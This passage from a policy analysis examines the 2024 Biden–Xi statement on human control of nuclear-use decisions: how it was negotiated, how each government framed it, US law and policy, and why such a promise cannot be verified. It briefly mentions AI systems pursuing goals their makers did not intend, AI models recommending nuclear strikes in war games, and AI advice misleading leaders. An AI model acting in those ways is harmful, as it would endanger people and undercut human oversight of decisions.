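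Bargaining may also have kept the sentence short. Chhabra said that US technology restrictions, the main Chinese complaint in Geneva, were "not up for pre-negotiation" in the AI talks. With no prospect of relief on chips, Beijing had little reason to agree to more than a statement of principle.

#### Chinese secrecy

China's well-documented secrecy about its nuclear forces may explain why the Lima text neither defines human control nor provides for verification, though this is an inference. A useful definition would have to specify which people must approve which steps, and China has not even made clear whether Xi could order a launch alone. Verification would have required China to disclose far more.

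Secrecy is a weaker explanation for why the statement leaves out the warning and advice that inform a decision. Britain, France and the United States covered those steps in 2022 without describing their systems, and China could have done the same. Beijing may instead have wanted to avoid limiting its options while it built up its early-warning network. According to The Washington Times, Chinese military writers have warned that AI could weaken the country's nuclear forces, apparently by helping an enemy find mobile missiles and submarines. A government with that fear might want to use AI to speed up its own warnings, and might not want to commit to a level of human involvement.

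The timing fits this reading, because China declined the broader Seoul text in September and accepted the narrower sentence two months later. But the Seoul Blueprint was also a long multilateral text about military AI in general, and it came from a summit hosted by a US ally. Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment told Breaking Defense in 2023 that Chinese diplomacy was "focused on rivaling and counterbalancing" American efforts to set standards in this area. Beijing could have declined the Blueprint to counter those efforts and still been willing to accept its nuclear clause elsewhere.

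#### American plans for AI

The US military also wanted to keep using AI. Strategic Command hoped AI would speed up decisions, so the Pentagon would probably have resisted a ban on its use in warning or planning. This may help explain why the Lima text does not ban any technology.

It does not explain why the text is narrower than the 2022 formula, which still lets machines help. The Biden administration stood by that formula. Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks repeated the US version of the pledge in November 2023, shortly before Woodside, and the United States later endorsed the Seoul wording. The broader wording would therefore have committed the United States to nothing new.

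US officials also seem to have asked China for the broader commitment. In June 2024, The Washington Times described the US goal as a Chinese commitment to keep humans in the loop for actions related to nuclear command and control. A month earlier, Dean had asked only for a statement that humans, and never AI, would decide whether to use nuclear weapons. US officials may therefore have been willing to accept the narrower promise before the final bargaining began. Sullivan told reporters in Lima that "you need to start somewhere", which suggests that the modest wording was partly an American choice, although he may have been defending the most that China would accept.

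#### Missing definitions

The two governments lacked a shared vocabulary. In Geneva, six months before Lima, they were still explaining to each other what they meant by "risk" and "safety". China also defines autonomous weapons unusually narrowly. According to Breaking Defense, it counts only systems that have no human oversight and that nobody can switch off once in action, which excludes nearly everything a military might want to build. If negotiators had applied a similar definition to nuclear command, a rule against autonomous systems could have left most uses of AI unrestricted.

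A longer text about particular systems would have forced the two sides to settle such differences or use wording vague enough to hide them. The Lima sentence avoids the problem partly by not mentioning AI. The lack of definitions is a good explanation for the absence of specific limits. But it would not have stopped the negotiators from adding "informing and executing", because governments often agree on words they have not defined, as these two did with "human control". No participant has been quoted giving the lack of definitions as the reason for the short text, so this explanation is also an inference.

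#### The end of Biden's term

The Lima meeting was Biden's last with Xi as president. Sullivan had said in August that he wanted to leave the relationship "on a stable basis", and he later said that the Americans felt more urgency than the Chinese. Negotiators under time pressure usually have to accept less. That pressure could also explain why the readouts gave no date for further talks, since an outgoing administration cannot commit its successor to attend.

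The deadline explains American behaviour better than Chinese behaviour. Beijing could have waited for Trump, and the Woodside summit had shown that the leaders could meet without agreeing on a sentence. The deadline probably affected the last stage, when Washington had to choose between a short text and none, but it did not cause the difficulty over wording, which had begun a year before the election.

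#### How the explanations combine

Most of these explanations could be true together. Chinese officials could have distrusted the proposal, worried about Russia and wanted to keep their command system secret, while the Americans were running out of time. Both militaries could also have wanted freedom to use AI.

The explanations differ mainly on which side kept the steps before and after the decision out of the text. The United States had already accepted the broader formula and had promoted it abroad for almost two years, while China had declined to support it in Seoul. Chinese resistance is therefore the more likely reason, and Washington probably did not hold out for more because it was in a hurry. Confirming this would require the drafts the two sides exchanged, or a Chinese negotiator's account to compare with Sullivan's.

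## How Washington and Beijing each explained the sentence

Sullivan explained the sentence to reporters in Lima on the day of the meeting. Chinese officials published the sentence but said almost nothing more about it in the following two weeks, so their interpretation has to be inferred from where they placed it and what they were saying elsewhere about nuclear danger.

### Sullivan's case for a first step

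In the White House briefing, Sullivan argued that two countries trying to reduce nuclear risk together need a "common basis", and that they get one by agreeing on basic principles and building from there. He considered human control over nuclear use a good place to begin because it was a "straightforward proposition". The two governments had not agreed on it at Woodside, and he said that their agreement now meant they were "building a foundation" for joint work on both nuclear risk reduction and AI safety.

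Sullivan told reporters that nobody was about to hand control of nuclear weapons to AI. He was worried about a "long-term strategic risk" that two nuclear powers with advanced AI might be unable to reach "a meeting of the minds on basically anything" in either field. If that is the problem, agreement on an easy point has some value because it gives the two sides practice in reaching agreement.

A reporter asked whether nuclear risk reduction meant arms control. Sullivan said it did not, and that he meant practices for "trying to avoid mistake and miscalculation". This distinction gave China a reason to take part. China has a much smaller arsenal than the United States and refuses to discuss numbers, but it could help prevent accidents without conceding anything about the size of its force.

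He said that responsible nuclear powers had an obligation to work towards further steps, but that he was "not projecting that there will be further steps" and that China would make its own choice. The incoming Trump administration had given him no assurances. He expected some of Biden's work on China to carry over "in the natural course of things", but did not say whether this included the nuclear sentence.

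### How well the argument holds

Before Trump met Xi in Beijing in May 2026, Chatham House credited the statement with easing fears that the major nuclear powers might automate launch decisions. Perhaps more importantly, it thought, the statement had shown that they could agree on the subject at all. It suggested that Trump and Xi reaffirm the commitment and then address the wider risk of AI errors in a crisis. Each government could explain how dangerous it thought particular weapons systems were, especially those using AI, and the other could correct its assumptions. The two could also add emergencies caused by AI to their crisis protocols and exercises. Chatham House called the exchange of assessments a possible "first step" towards a dialogue on strategic stability, so it thought that such a dialogue had not yet begun a year and a half after Lima.

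Michael Sheridan, a biographer of Xi, wrote for the think tank CEPA that the sentence was a "clue" that China might engage seriously with the West on strategic arms, because Russia's loose talk of using nuclear weapons had alarmed Beijing. He inferred from Sullivan's briefing that the two governments had held much deeper talks than outsiders had guessed. But Sullivan later said they spent about a year on the one sentence, which suggests that the talks were difficult rather than broad.

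Starting from a principle is reasonable, and some evidence suggests that it can work. From 2019, the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing ran an unofficial dialogue on AI and national security. Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* credits five years of these talks with laying the groundwork for the Lima statement, although Brookings has an obvious interest in that conclusion. *Opportunities in Dialogues Regarding AI*, by Xiao and Zhu, reports that the participants set up a working group on vocabulary and agreed on 25 terms. They still disagreed about how to distinguish autonomy from intelligence. Officials trying to define "human control" could have similar trouble.

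Nuclear powers have also agreed on principles without making much more progress. In January 2022 the leaders of China, France, Russia, Britain and the United States affirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". Two and a half years later, China suspended its arms control talks with the United States.

Brookings also defends the principle on its merits, with Cold War cases. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, reasoned that a real attack would be far larger and did not recommend retaliation. The sensors had picked up sunlight reflected from clouds. Brookings argues that an AI system trained on the doctrine of the time might have recommended a launch, but admits that a very good one might not have. Nobody can test this, but it is a reason to think the "straightforward proposition" was worth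 stating.

China's earlier refusal is the best-supported part of Sullivan's argument. The Woodside summit had produced no sentence on nuclear weapons, and China had declined the Seoul text only two months before Lima. A US Institute of Peace analysis and NHPR's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024) both described Lima as the first time China had made such a statement.

China's reasons for agreeing are less clear. When reporters asked whether China's position had changed, Sullivan said only that there had been no agreement at Woodside and there was one now, and invited them to "fill in the gaps". China may have changed its mind about AI in nuclear command, or only about endorsing a principle with the United States. In September 2024 Tong Zhao said that China was taking part in international talks but was wary of specific promises that could limit its options later (APLN's *Why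 US-China Rivalry ‘Impedes’ Global Efforts to Regulate Artificial Intelligence*). The Lima sentence contains no specific commitments, so China could accept it without giving up that caution.

The weakest part of the explanations is the idea that the sentence laid a foundation for later work. Sullivan and Wang Yi had probably negotiated it themselves, Sullivan was due to leave office nine weeks later, and neither readout assigned the subject to anyone else. Renshaw and Hunnicutt reported at the time that it was unclear whether any talks would follow. The Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, called the statement a "great achievement" at face value, but warned that nothing guaranteed a formal agreement (Center for AI Policy's *Biden and Xi’s Statement on AI and Nuclear Is Just the Tip* (2024)). The Lima meeting showed that the two governments could agree, but it didn't give their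 officials a forum for further talks.

Sullivan has since shifted his emphasis towards AI. In his January 2026 essay, he described the Lima sentence as the first substantive joint statement on the national-security risks of AI, and called for sustained, senior-level diplomacy on those risks. He included the danger that military AI could accidentally start or escalate a conflict, but most of his examples did not involve nuclear command: terrorists using AI to make biological weapons, automated trading crashing a market, and AI systems pursuing goals their makers did not intend.

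He also thought that nuclear arms control was only a partial model for this work. Inspectors can count missiles but not algorithms, and the same AI model can serve science or cause great harm. In the United States, competing private companies, not the government, develop the technology. His account treats the sentence mainly as a matter of AI governance, as China had in 2024.

### How Beijing presented the meeting

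In its overview of the summit, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs wrote that Xi had met Biden "upon request", which presents the meeting as an American initiative. The nuclear sentence comes in a paragraph about AI, after a reference to the two countries' "candid and constructive dialogue" on the technology. Elsewhere the spokesperson listed counter-narcotics, climate change, AI and people-to-people exchanges as the fields in which the presidents had reviewed "important progress" since Woodside, but did not list nuclear risk reduction. The overview also praised the dialogues on military relations, trade and finance, but did not mention one on nuclear weapons.

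Like Beijing, the White House introduced the sentence by first mentioning the AI dialogue, as the copy of its readout in Blätter's *Biden und Xi betonen die Notwendigkeit* (2024) shows. But Sullivan later described the sentence as a step in nuclear risk reduction, and the Chinese spokespeople who took questions over the next two weeks did not.

At the Chinese Foreign Ministry's regular briefing on 18 November, two days after the summit, nobody asked about the nuclear sentence and the spokesperson, Lin Jian, did not bring it up. Asked about Xi's trip to Lima, Lin described Xi's proposals to the Asia-Pacific forum on trade, green innovation and development. He mentioned AI only as a field for exchange and cooperation (transcript: China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian’s Regular Press Conference on November 18, 2024*, 2024).

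Ten days later, a reporter asked the Defence Ministry how it saw military relations with the United States after Lima. Senior Colonel Wu Qian called for a relationship of "non-conflict and non-confrontation" and did not mention nuclear weapons. Later in the briefing, when discussing encounters between ships and aircraft, he spoke of reducing "the risks of misunderstanding and miscalculation", almost the words Sullivan had used to define nuclear risk reduction. Officers from the two countries had discussed such encounters in Qingdao earlier that month (China's Ministry of National Defense's *Regular Press Conference of the Ministry of National Defense on November 28* (2024)).

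These omissions are weak evidence, since spokespeople mostly answer what reporters ask. A remark Lin made for China's Foreign Ministry on 21 November, five days after the leaders affirmed human control, is more informative. He said that the United States had "elevated the role of nuclear weapons in its national security strategy" and thereby "increased nuclear risks", according to TASS's *China slams US nuclear policy for undermining global stability*.

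### No first use as the main safeguard

China accepts nuclear risk reduction as a goal but disagrees with Washington about which measures reduce the risk most. In 2023, it submitted a working paper titled "Nuclear risk reduction" to a Non-Proliferation Treaty meeting. At a side event the following year, China said that it attached "great importance" to the subject and pointed to two new papers, one on no first use and one on security assurances for states without nuclear weapons.

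China submitted its no-first-use paper on 12 July 2024, four months before the Lima meeting. *No-first-use of Nuclear Weapons Initiative* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, 2024) urges the five recognised nuclear-weapon states to conclude a treaty on mutual no first use, or at least issue a political statement. In a statement to the series of meetings where it submitted the paper, China presented the proposal as part of cooperation "to reduce strategic risks".

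China argues that nobody can win a nuclear war, so nuclear weapons are useful only for deterring others from using or threatening to use them. A state that needs them only for this can promise not to use them first. When every nuclear state makes that promise, the weapons matter less in their military plans, and China expects this to build trust, discourage an arms race and lower the risk of nuclear war. Requiring human control of launch decisions would not change those plans, because a president could still order a surprise nuclear attack without violating the Lima sentence.

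The paper contains draft elements for the treaty. Each party would pledge not to use nuclear weapons first against another party "at any time and under any circumstances". Each would also support the early conclusion of a second treaty banning the use or threat of nuclear weapons against states that have none. The no-first-use treaty would last indefinitely and allow no reservations, but a party could withdraw if extraordinary events endangered its supreme interests. The draft does not provide for inspections or mention AI.

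China had been making this case for decades. It adopted a no-first-use pledge in October 1964, on the day of its first nuclear test. In 1994 it sent a draft no-first-use treaty to the other four nuclear-weapon states and signed a joint statement with Russia on mutual no first use. From Beijing's point of view, the United States had spent thirty years rejecting the most important risk-reduction measure. The treaty was still China's main arms control proposal a month before Lima, when *Evaluating Current Arms-control Proposals* (Woolf, Sokov and Dai, 2024) compared it with American and Russian ideas.

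Many Chinese officials and scholars also believe that nuclear problems depend on the wider political relationship. The officials' message, as Zhao (2024) summarised it in *Political Drivers of China's Changing Nuclear Policy*, was that the two countries should stabilise political relations before taking up nuclear issues. One school of Chinese scholars, represented by Men Honghua of Tongji University, regards nuclear weapons as only one of many influences on stability between states. According to Brookings' *Chinese perspectives on strategic stability engagement with the United States*, this view is influential among academics and foreign policy practitioners. Anyone who holds it would expect little from a technical safeguard agreed during disputes over Taiwan and chips.

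The other nuclear powers have not accepted China's no-first-use proposal. Alberque (2025) calls it a "non-starter" for all four and argues that wider adoption of no first use could make war more likely. He wants other states to press China to be more open about its arsenal, engage in arms control and stop threatening its neighbours. The United States has long kept the option of first use partly to reassure allies who fear a conventional attack. A pledge is also hard to trust because inspectors cannot verify what a government intends to do in a war.

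A no-first-use pledge also would not stop a government from launching on a false warning. Human control is meant to address that danger, since a person checking the warning might prevent the launch, but it does nothing about a leader who wants to strike first. Because the two measures deal with different dangers, China could support both without contradicting itself. Chinese officials may see the Lima sentence this way, but that is an inference from their wider nuclear diplomacy. The Foreign Ministry's overview of the summit does not mention no first use.

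### What Chinese scholars made of it

Chinese scholars have been more specific than their government, and they disagree with one another. Their work can show which ideas are acceptable in Beijing, but it is not official policy.

Before Lima, Wang Yifan and Zhu Rongsheng of Tsinghua doubted that AI talks should deal with nuclear weapons at all. In January 2024 they wrote that the two countries had more room for agreement on subjects such as crime, terrorism and AI-generated video than on military matters. They thought Washington had dropped the nuclear clause from its own declaration because strategic forces are sensitive, AI is widespread and inspections would be difficult. They also thought the major AI powers were unlikely to agree on this kind of arms control in the short term (CSIS's *What Topics Can Be Discussed in the China-U.S. Artificial Intelligence Dialogue*). The Lima sentence,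 agreed ten months later, set no limits and required no inspections, so it did not disprove their forecast.

In an interview translated by the newsletter Geopolitechs, the political scientist Zheng Yongnian said he hoped the AI dialogue would not become a new "nuclear weapons negotiation" like those of the Cold War. He was speaking about AI diplomacy in general, not launch decisions, but his remark suggests why a Chinese official might welcome a sentence about nuclear weapons in an AI text but not want the talks to adopt the methods of arms control.

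Scholars returned to the sentence in May 2026, when Trump visited Beijing and the two governments agreed to resume official AI talks. Sun, of Tsinghua, takes the view closest to Sullivan's. He calls the Lima principle a "solid foundation" for managing AI risks in the military field. He would bring in other nuclear powers and extend the principle to other weapons systems that have a strong deterrent effect. He also wants experts to divide nuclear operations into steps to find out where AI creates risks, and to consider the possible benefits of AI in nuclear systems.

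But Sun advises governments to promote and deepen the principle they already share "rather than rushing into substantive military dialogues". He would have think tanks, scholars and retired officers do the preparatory work. This is slower than Sullivan's plan for sustained, senior-level talks, although it avoids asking serving officers to discuss secret systems with a rival.

Cai Cuihong of Fudan University in Shanghai has proposed an agenda for the official AI dialogue that covers cyberattacks, fraud, loss of control over autonomous systems and "AI-related red lines in nuclear command", according to aisafetychina's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. She insists on reciprocity and says China would not accept being "folded passively" into rules the United States had written alone. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition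 and Cooperation* (2026), from the centre where she is deputy director, also treats the sentence as a product of AI diplomacy, describing it as a milestone that many observers took as a sign that the AI dialogue could extend into "broader strategic domains".

Not everyone in this group puts nuclear weapons on the agenda. Xiao Qian, deputy director of Sun's centre at Tsinghua, proposed a detailed programme for the renewed talks in August 2026. It covers misuse of AI by terrorists and criminals, failures of advanced systems, and effects on jobs and children. Xiao (2026), in *中美应共同推进人工智能安全建设*, warns that one side could mistake a false warning from an AI system for a deliberate attack, and recommends emergency contact points between agencies. She does not mention the Lima sentence or nuclear command. She also notes that Beijing has not published a clear agenda, so neither her article nor Cai's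 shows what Chinese negotiators will raise.

### Nuclear diplomacy or AI governance

Both governments accept that a human should decide on nuclear use, and both published the sentence in a passage on AI, but they describe the commitment differently. In 2024, Sullivan treated it as part of nuclear risk reduction as well as AI safety. Chinese officials have presented it as a point of AI governance and have kept their proposals for reducing nuclear danger separate.

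If the sentence is part of nuclear diplomacy, arms control officials should negotiate next, along with officers who know how their countries handle warnings and launch orders. They could discuss what "human control" requires and which steps it applies to. But China had suspended the arms control talks over US arms sales to Taiwan. Chinese officials would also have to discuss a command system they have kept almost entirely secret.

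The AI dialogue avoids both problems. Even before Lima, *Parsing the Inaugural China-US AI Talks* (2024), from Singapore's RSIS, suggested that future rounds take up human control of nuclear weapons. But the delegations in Geneva did not include the defence ministries. In 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the American side of the planned talks, and his main aim was to keep powerful AI models away from "non-state actors". Finance and technology officials can repeat the Lima principle, but they cannot say what a duty officer must check before a warning reaches the president.

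The classification also affects how each government would judge the other's conduct. If China attended every round of AI talks but kept refusing nuclear talks, it could say it was following up on the Lima statement. An American official who shared Sullivan's 2024 reading would conclude that the nuclear half of the work had not begun.

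## The argument that it cost neither side anything

One of the two main criticisms of the Lima statement is that Biden and Xi gave up nothing by making it. On this view, the statement changed neither government's behaviour because people already made the launch decision in both countries, neither government was planning to hand it to a machine, and neither could check whether the other kept its word.

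### American policy before Lima

The Department of Defense's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* (2022) had already promised to keep a human in the loop, in stricter terms than the Lima sentence. The promise ends a passage on unintended escalation, which also explains why a president should have time to exercise control. According to the review, US forces could survive a first strike, so the country did not have to rely on launching under attack, and the most plausible crises would leave time for full deliberation.

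On 24 October 2024, about three weeks before the Lima meeting, Biden signed National Security Memorandum 25 on AI. The Arms Control Association's *Biden Sets AI Rules for National Security* describes an accompanying framework that regulated prohibited uses, high-impact uses and uses affecting federal personnel. SecurityWeek reported that the prohibitions covered any system that would "automate the deployment of nuclear weapons". The White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024) also told the armed forces to follow the 2023 political declaration on military AI. That declaration no longer had a nuclear clause, so the framework's own ban filled that gap.

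In December 2024, Congress used the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2025 to make it US policy that AI should not weaken the requirement for "positive human actions" in carrying out a president's decisions on nuclear use (U.S. Congress, *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*). Nextgov's *FY2025 NDAA angles to enhance DOD's AI and quantum sciences capabilities* (2024) connected the provision with the position Biden and Xi had taken, but the idea predated the Lima meeting. In July, Senator Ed Markey and three colleagues had proposed writing the posture review's "in the loop" standard into law (Congressional Record, 2024).

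The enacted text is weaker than Markey's. It protects the execution of the president's decision but does not require human involvement in the warnings and advice behind it. In the same section, Congress welcomed AI for strengthening early-warning networks and making planning more efficient. The provision is also only a statement of policy, with no penalty for ignoring it.

### Which American rules survive

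On 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued by Trump, rescinded Biden's AI memorandum along with "associated guidance", which almost certainly includes the framework and its nuclear ban. Its public text does not mention nuclear weapons, but it orders a classified annex on "sensitive national security issues", due by early September, which could contain a replacement.

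The revocation is poor evidence that the administration wants automated launches. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) criticizes the old memorandum for imposing "ideological mandates" and leaving the military dependent on single vendors, but neither complaint concerns nuclear command. The new memorandum also holds commanders accountable for AI and defines the chain of command as a succession of individuals. In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Nguyen and Horowitz give separate assessments of it. Horowitz finds "more continuity than change", although he questions whether anyone trusts this White House to carry it out. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI*, by the privacy group EPIC, objects that agencies get little guidance on protecting constitutional rights. For nuclear weapons, the main loss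 is the public prohibition, since Chinese officials cannot read whatever may have replaced it.

It is unclear whether the 2022 posture review still guides the Pentagon. Trump's memorandum did not directly revoke the review, because the review predates Biden's memorandum and was not issued under it. But a posture review records one administration's policy, and the next administration can drop it without saying so. Section 1638 appears to remain in force, because a president cannot repeal a statute by memorandum and Trump's memorandum directs agencies to act "consistent with applicable law".

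Some members of Congress want a stronger law. The *AI Guardrails Act 1 Pager* (2026) from Senator Slotkin's office describes a bill, proposed in March, that would stop the Pentagon from using AI to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. In June, the Senate Armed Services Committee put a similar ban into its draft defence act for fiscal 2027. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that this ban would cover any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". The committee left out Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposal to ban AI from nuclear targeting as well.

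The House committee's version was less specific and deferred more to the Pentagon. By mid-October the full House had passed its bill. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compares that bill with the Senate committee's text, the only Senate version available at the time.

American policy before Lima therefore supports the critics' argument. That policy has since become less secure, because its most explicit ban depended on a president's signature and lasted less than two years.

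### How much is known about China

The public evidence about Chinese practice before Lima is mostly indirect. The separate storage of its warheads and its no-first-use pledge suggest China had less need for speed than a country planning to strike first. Leaders who keep tight control over their generals also seem unlikely to give launch authority to software.

But centralised control only shows who holds the authority, not how Xi would receive a warning or what would happen if an attack killed the leadership. A government that fears such an attack can guarantee retaliation by allowing officers to launch on their own authority or preparing an automatic system. One that insists on political control might object less to the automatic system. If China is moving towards launching on warning, as the Pentagon believes, it would also have more reason to value speed. This reasoning about incentives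 is speculative and is not evidence that China has built or planned such a system.

The Lima statement made China's public position clearer, even if Chinese practice stayed the same. China had published little on the subject. In its list of national pledges, Lin's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* quotes policy documents from 2022 for the United States, Britain and France, but only the official report of the Lima meeting for China. China's UN ambassador had called for human control of "relevant weapon systems" eight months before the meeting, but that was a general appeal about military AI. Nover (2024), in *China says no to AI-powered nukes*, called Lima a "big victory" for Biden, noting that Washington had already banned AI control of nuclear weapons while Beijing had resisted a public declaration.

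### Why neither side had much reason to automate

The Center for AI Policy argued in 2024 that human control of nuclear weapons was far easier to agree on than limits on other autonomous weapons. A drone that reacts faster than the enemy's can win a battle, so an army that gives it up loses an advantage. Letting a computer decide when to launch nuclear weapons, however, could start a war by mistake and destroy the country that built it. It also brings little benefit if enough weapons would survive an attack for the leader to retaliate later. The group added that AI models had tended to suggest nuclear strikes in war games, which is a reason not to give them the decision.

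These incentives could change. Lin describes how AI and better sensors might one day locate missile submarines, which countries rely on to survive a first strike. A government that expected to lose most of its arsenal within minutes might find automatic retaliation more attractive than it did in 2024. The Lima statement has no expiry date, so it also applies to systems that neither government wanted at the time, and it could become inconvenient later even if it required no sacrifice when it was made.

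### Why software is harder to inspect than missiles

The United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, had practical ways to check limits on nuclear missiles. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) describes how they watched each other's forces by satellite. Under the stricter treaties, they also declared the number, type and location of their weapons. Inspectors visited the sites, mostly to make simple measurements, and radars tracked test flights. According to Baker, the strongest of these systems had no known major failures, although weaker earlier ones missed some serious violations.

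If inspectors could enter a nuclear command centre in Beijing or Nebraska, they would see people at consoles and racks of servers. Those servers could run a program that shows an officer a warning and waits for approval, or one that waits thirty seconds and then forwards a launch order by itself. The difference might be one setting, and it would not change the building, the hardware or the number of people in the room.

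To find that setting, the inspectors would have to read the code running on the machines. Lin points out that a determined government could disguise what the code was for. Reading the code is even less useful for a machine-learning system, because its rules lie in a vast number of numerical values that people generally cannot interpret. Technicians could also replace the software after the inspectors left, which they could not do with a missile silo.

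Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, consider how a country could prove that the AI model it submits for testing is the one it uses. One option is a secure area on a chip that runs only code both sides have approved. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips could withstand tampering by a well-resourced state. A nuclear command system would pose a further problem, since code that proved a human was in control could also show an enemy how to deceive or disable the system. That risk did not arise when Washington and Moscow told each other where their nuclear bases were, because knowing a base's location does not let an enemy interfere with a launch order.

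Baker is more hopeful about verifying rules on training very large AI models, because it takes thousands of specialised chips that inspectors could track. That approach would not work here, because a program that launches missiles when a sensor trips could run on an ordinary computer and need not use AI. Human control also depends on training, procedure and time, which do not appear in the code.

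Lin concludes that any international agreement to limit AI in nuclear command would be "fundamentally unverifiable". The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* also warns that countries may be unable to verify human control of each other's weapons. But Lin is mainly concerned with AI that could help one country destroy another's nuclear forces. Each side would want proof that its rival had given up such a capability before doing the same. He treats the dangers of a country's own use of AI separately, because a government can reduce them through restraint, whatever its rival does.

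The Lima promise mostly concerns each country's own restraint. Cheating would bring little advantage and considerable danger, so both countries might keep the promise without inspections. That is a good reason to think the promise can have value even though it can't be verified. But it doesn't rebut the argument that neither side gave anything up, because a government with little to gain from cheating also gives up little by promising not to cheat.

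### What partial evidence could show

Without inspections, each government can still look for signs that the other's practice matches its promise. Published doctrine is one sign, because a government that later contradicts its doctrine can expect others to cite it. Laws are usually better evidence, at least in the United States, where Congress has to change them in public. Chinese officials can read Section 1638, follow the debate on the Senate ban and listen to American generals testify, while American officials have far less to read about China.

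Officers from the two countries could also describe their procedures to each other in general terms, without giving away codes or locations. They could explain how many people must confirm a warning, whether any step goes ahead if nobody responds, and what happens when the leader cannot be reached. The other side could then compare the answers with published doctrine, military exercises and its own intelligence. Contradictions would be a warning, although finding none would not prove that humans were in control.

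Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and whistleblowers to help verify AI agreements generally. Whistleblowers are a less realistic source here, because an officer who exposed a secret launch system would take an enormous personal risk, especially in China.

The lack of verification also makes the critics' conclusion less certain. If outsiders cannot see how China's command system works, they cannot rule out that the Lima statement changed it.

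### When costless statements carry information

Game theorists call a statement "cheap talk" if the speaker loses nothing by making it and is not bound by it, and if no one can check it. Such a statement can still be informative, but only if speakers with different intentions would tend to say different things. Two captains approaching each other in a narrow channel can believe each other's radio messages about which side they will take, because both want to avoid a collision. A poker player who announces a strong hand conveys nothing, because someone with a weak hand might say the same.

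Suppose that, before Lima, American officials saw a 90 per cent chance that China would keep humans in charge of launch decisions. If a Chinese government that planned to automate those decisions would have endorsed the sentence as readily as one that did not, the estimate should stay at 90 per cent. If a government with such a plan would have endorsed it only half the time, while one without would always have done so, the estimate should rise to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5), or about 95 per cent. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why American officials could not have learned much about automation from the sentence. They were already fairly confident, so their estimate had little room to rise.

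A government's reasons for automating launch decisions would affect whether it hesitated to sign. An automatic retaliation system deters an enemy only if the enemy knows about it, so a government that wanted one as a deterrent would have to reveal it and might avoid promising human control. A government that wanted to automate secretly, to save time or because it distrusted its officers, could sign without hesitation, so the Lima statement is almost no evidence against a secret system and weak evidence against a publicly known one.

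China's long reluctance is more informative. Sullivan said the negotiation took more than a year, and a government would normally agree sooner to a statement that required it to give up nothing. Beijing may have worried about friction with Russia, or about setting a precedent by accepting an American proposal. If so, its agreement showed that it was willing to accept some diplomatic disadvantage to cooperate with Washington on a nuclear subject. That was useful to know because the Department of Defense had complained in the 2022 posture review of "little progress" in strategic dialogue with China despite consistent American efforts.

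But China would have faced much the same drawbacks whether or not it planned to automate its launches. Its agreement is therefore better evidence about its diplomacy than about its command system. The delay may also have been ordinary bargaining, or Beijing may have considered the subject a low priority. The main account of the delay comes from Sullivan.

A less reassuring explanation is that China hesitated because it wanted to keep the option of automating launch decisions. If so, agreeing was a real concession, and the critics would be wrong to say that China gave up nothing.

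The promise required almost no change from the United States, since its existing policy was stricter. The statement also did not give Washington lasting confidence in its rivals' restraint. In the White House memorandum of June 2026, Trump accused unnamed competitors of using military AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight". He was not referring specifically to nuclear weapons, and his administration had not negotiated the Lima statement.

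### What the promise could still do

A promise that nobody can verify may still make some actions politically harder. If China announced an automatic retaliation system, it would be publicly contradicting Xi. The political damage would be greatest for a system that a government has to advertise. A secret system would avoid that damage unless an accident, a leak or a defector exposed it. Even then, the government could argue that it had kept its word, because "human control" is vague. An American president would face questions from Congress and the press, while Chinese leaders would have to worry mainly about other governments.

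The promise could also influence officials within each country. In November 2024 it added little for American officials, who already had more detailed instructions. In China, a principle that Xi has endorsed gives an officer or engineer an argument they can safely make against a design that removes humans from the launch decision. The Central Military Commission may have turned the principle into an order, but such an order would probably be secret. An influence on Chinese officials is plausible, but nobody outside the system can measure it.

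Later negotiators could use the sentence as a starting point, since American and Chinese officials would at least not have to argue again about the principle of human control. SIPRI's *Advancing governance at the nexus* (2025) found that four months after Lima there was still no dedicated framework for governing AI in nuclear weapons, and that existing initiatives had mostly focused on human control.

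The history of arms control gives some support to starting small. Baker found that all the strongest nuclear verification systems grew out of weaker ones. The United States and the Soviet Union, for example, accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before long-range ones. But even their early agreements limited identifiable weapons, and each side had some way of checking what the other did. The Lima statement has neither feature. Talks in which officers explained who must approve a launch, and at which steps, would more closely resemble those early agreements.

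## The argument that it leaves out the main danger

The second main criticism of the Lima statement is that it guards against an unlikely danger and leaves out two more likely ones. An AI system could mislead a leader in the minutes before a launch decision, or AI could push a conventional war towards nuclear use. In both cases a person would still make the decision to use nuclear weapons, so neither government would have violated the statement.

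On 12 November 2024, four days before Biden and Xi met, the Arms Control Association published a paper by Michael Klare and Xiaodon Liang that made this argument about the American promise to keep a human in the loop. They wanted to keep that promise, but warned that leaders might end up "more trapped by AI advice than empowered to navigate crises". The objection applies even more strongly to the Biden–Xi statement, which covers fewer steps than the American promise.

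In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, Lin imagines a warning system with no people in it. Software processes the data from satellites and radars and gives the leader a high-confidence recommendation. This would technically keep a human in the loop, but the leader would have no other information to judge the recommendation by. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, also argues that bringing AI into two nuclear powers' decision-making creates new risks. She quotes a 2021 Chinese position paper that listed "the deepening of strategic miscalculation" among the risks of military AI. The Chinese government had therefore identified this danger three years before it agreed to the 2024 statement, which does not cover it.

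### China's faster warning system

A misleading AI assessment would be more dangerous if China launched on warning, because its leaders could not wait out a false alarm.

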